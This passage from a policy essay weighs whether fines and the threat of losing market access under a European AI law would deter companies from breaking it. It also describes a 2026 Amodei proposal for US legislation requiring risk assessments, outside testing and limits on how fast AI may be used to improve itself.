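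For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the largest fine would be $1.2 billion. If breaking the rules earned it $3 billion and it had a 50% chance of paying that fine, the expected penalty would be only $0.6 billion, so cheating would be profitable. If the penalty also included losing a European market worth $8 billion, the expected penalty would rise to $4.6 billion and cheating would be unprofitable. The threat to market access therefore matters more than the fine, much as trade restrictions helped to enforce the Montreal Protocol. It is too early to know whether the Commission would exclude a leading American company and risk a dispute with Washington. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, which rival states fear most.

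In November, Amodei (2026) went beyond voluntary promises and proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI may be used to improve itself and slow the most advanced development. Because its American competitors would face the same limits, Anthropic might gain from the law, as DuPont did from a worldwide rule on CFCs. The law would also remove part of the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. But it would not bind developers in China, and Amodei still opposes any slowdown that would let authoritarian states build the technology first.
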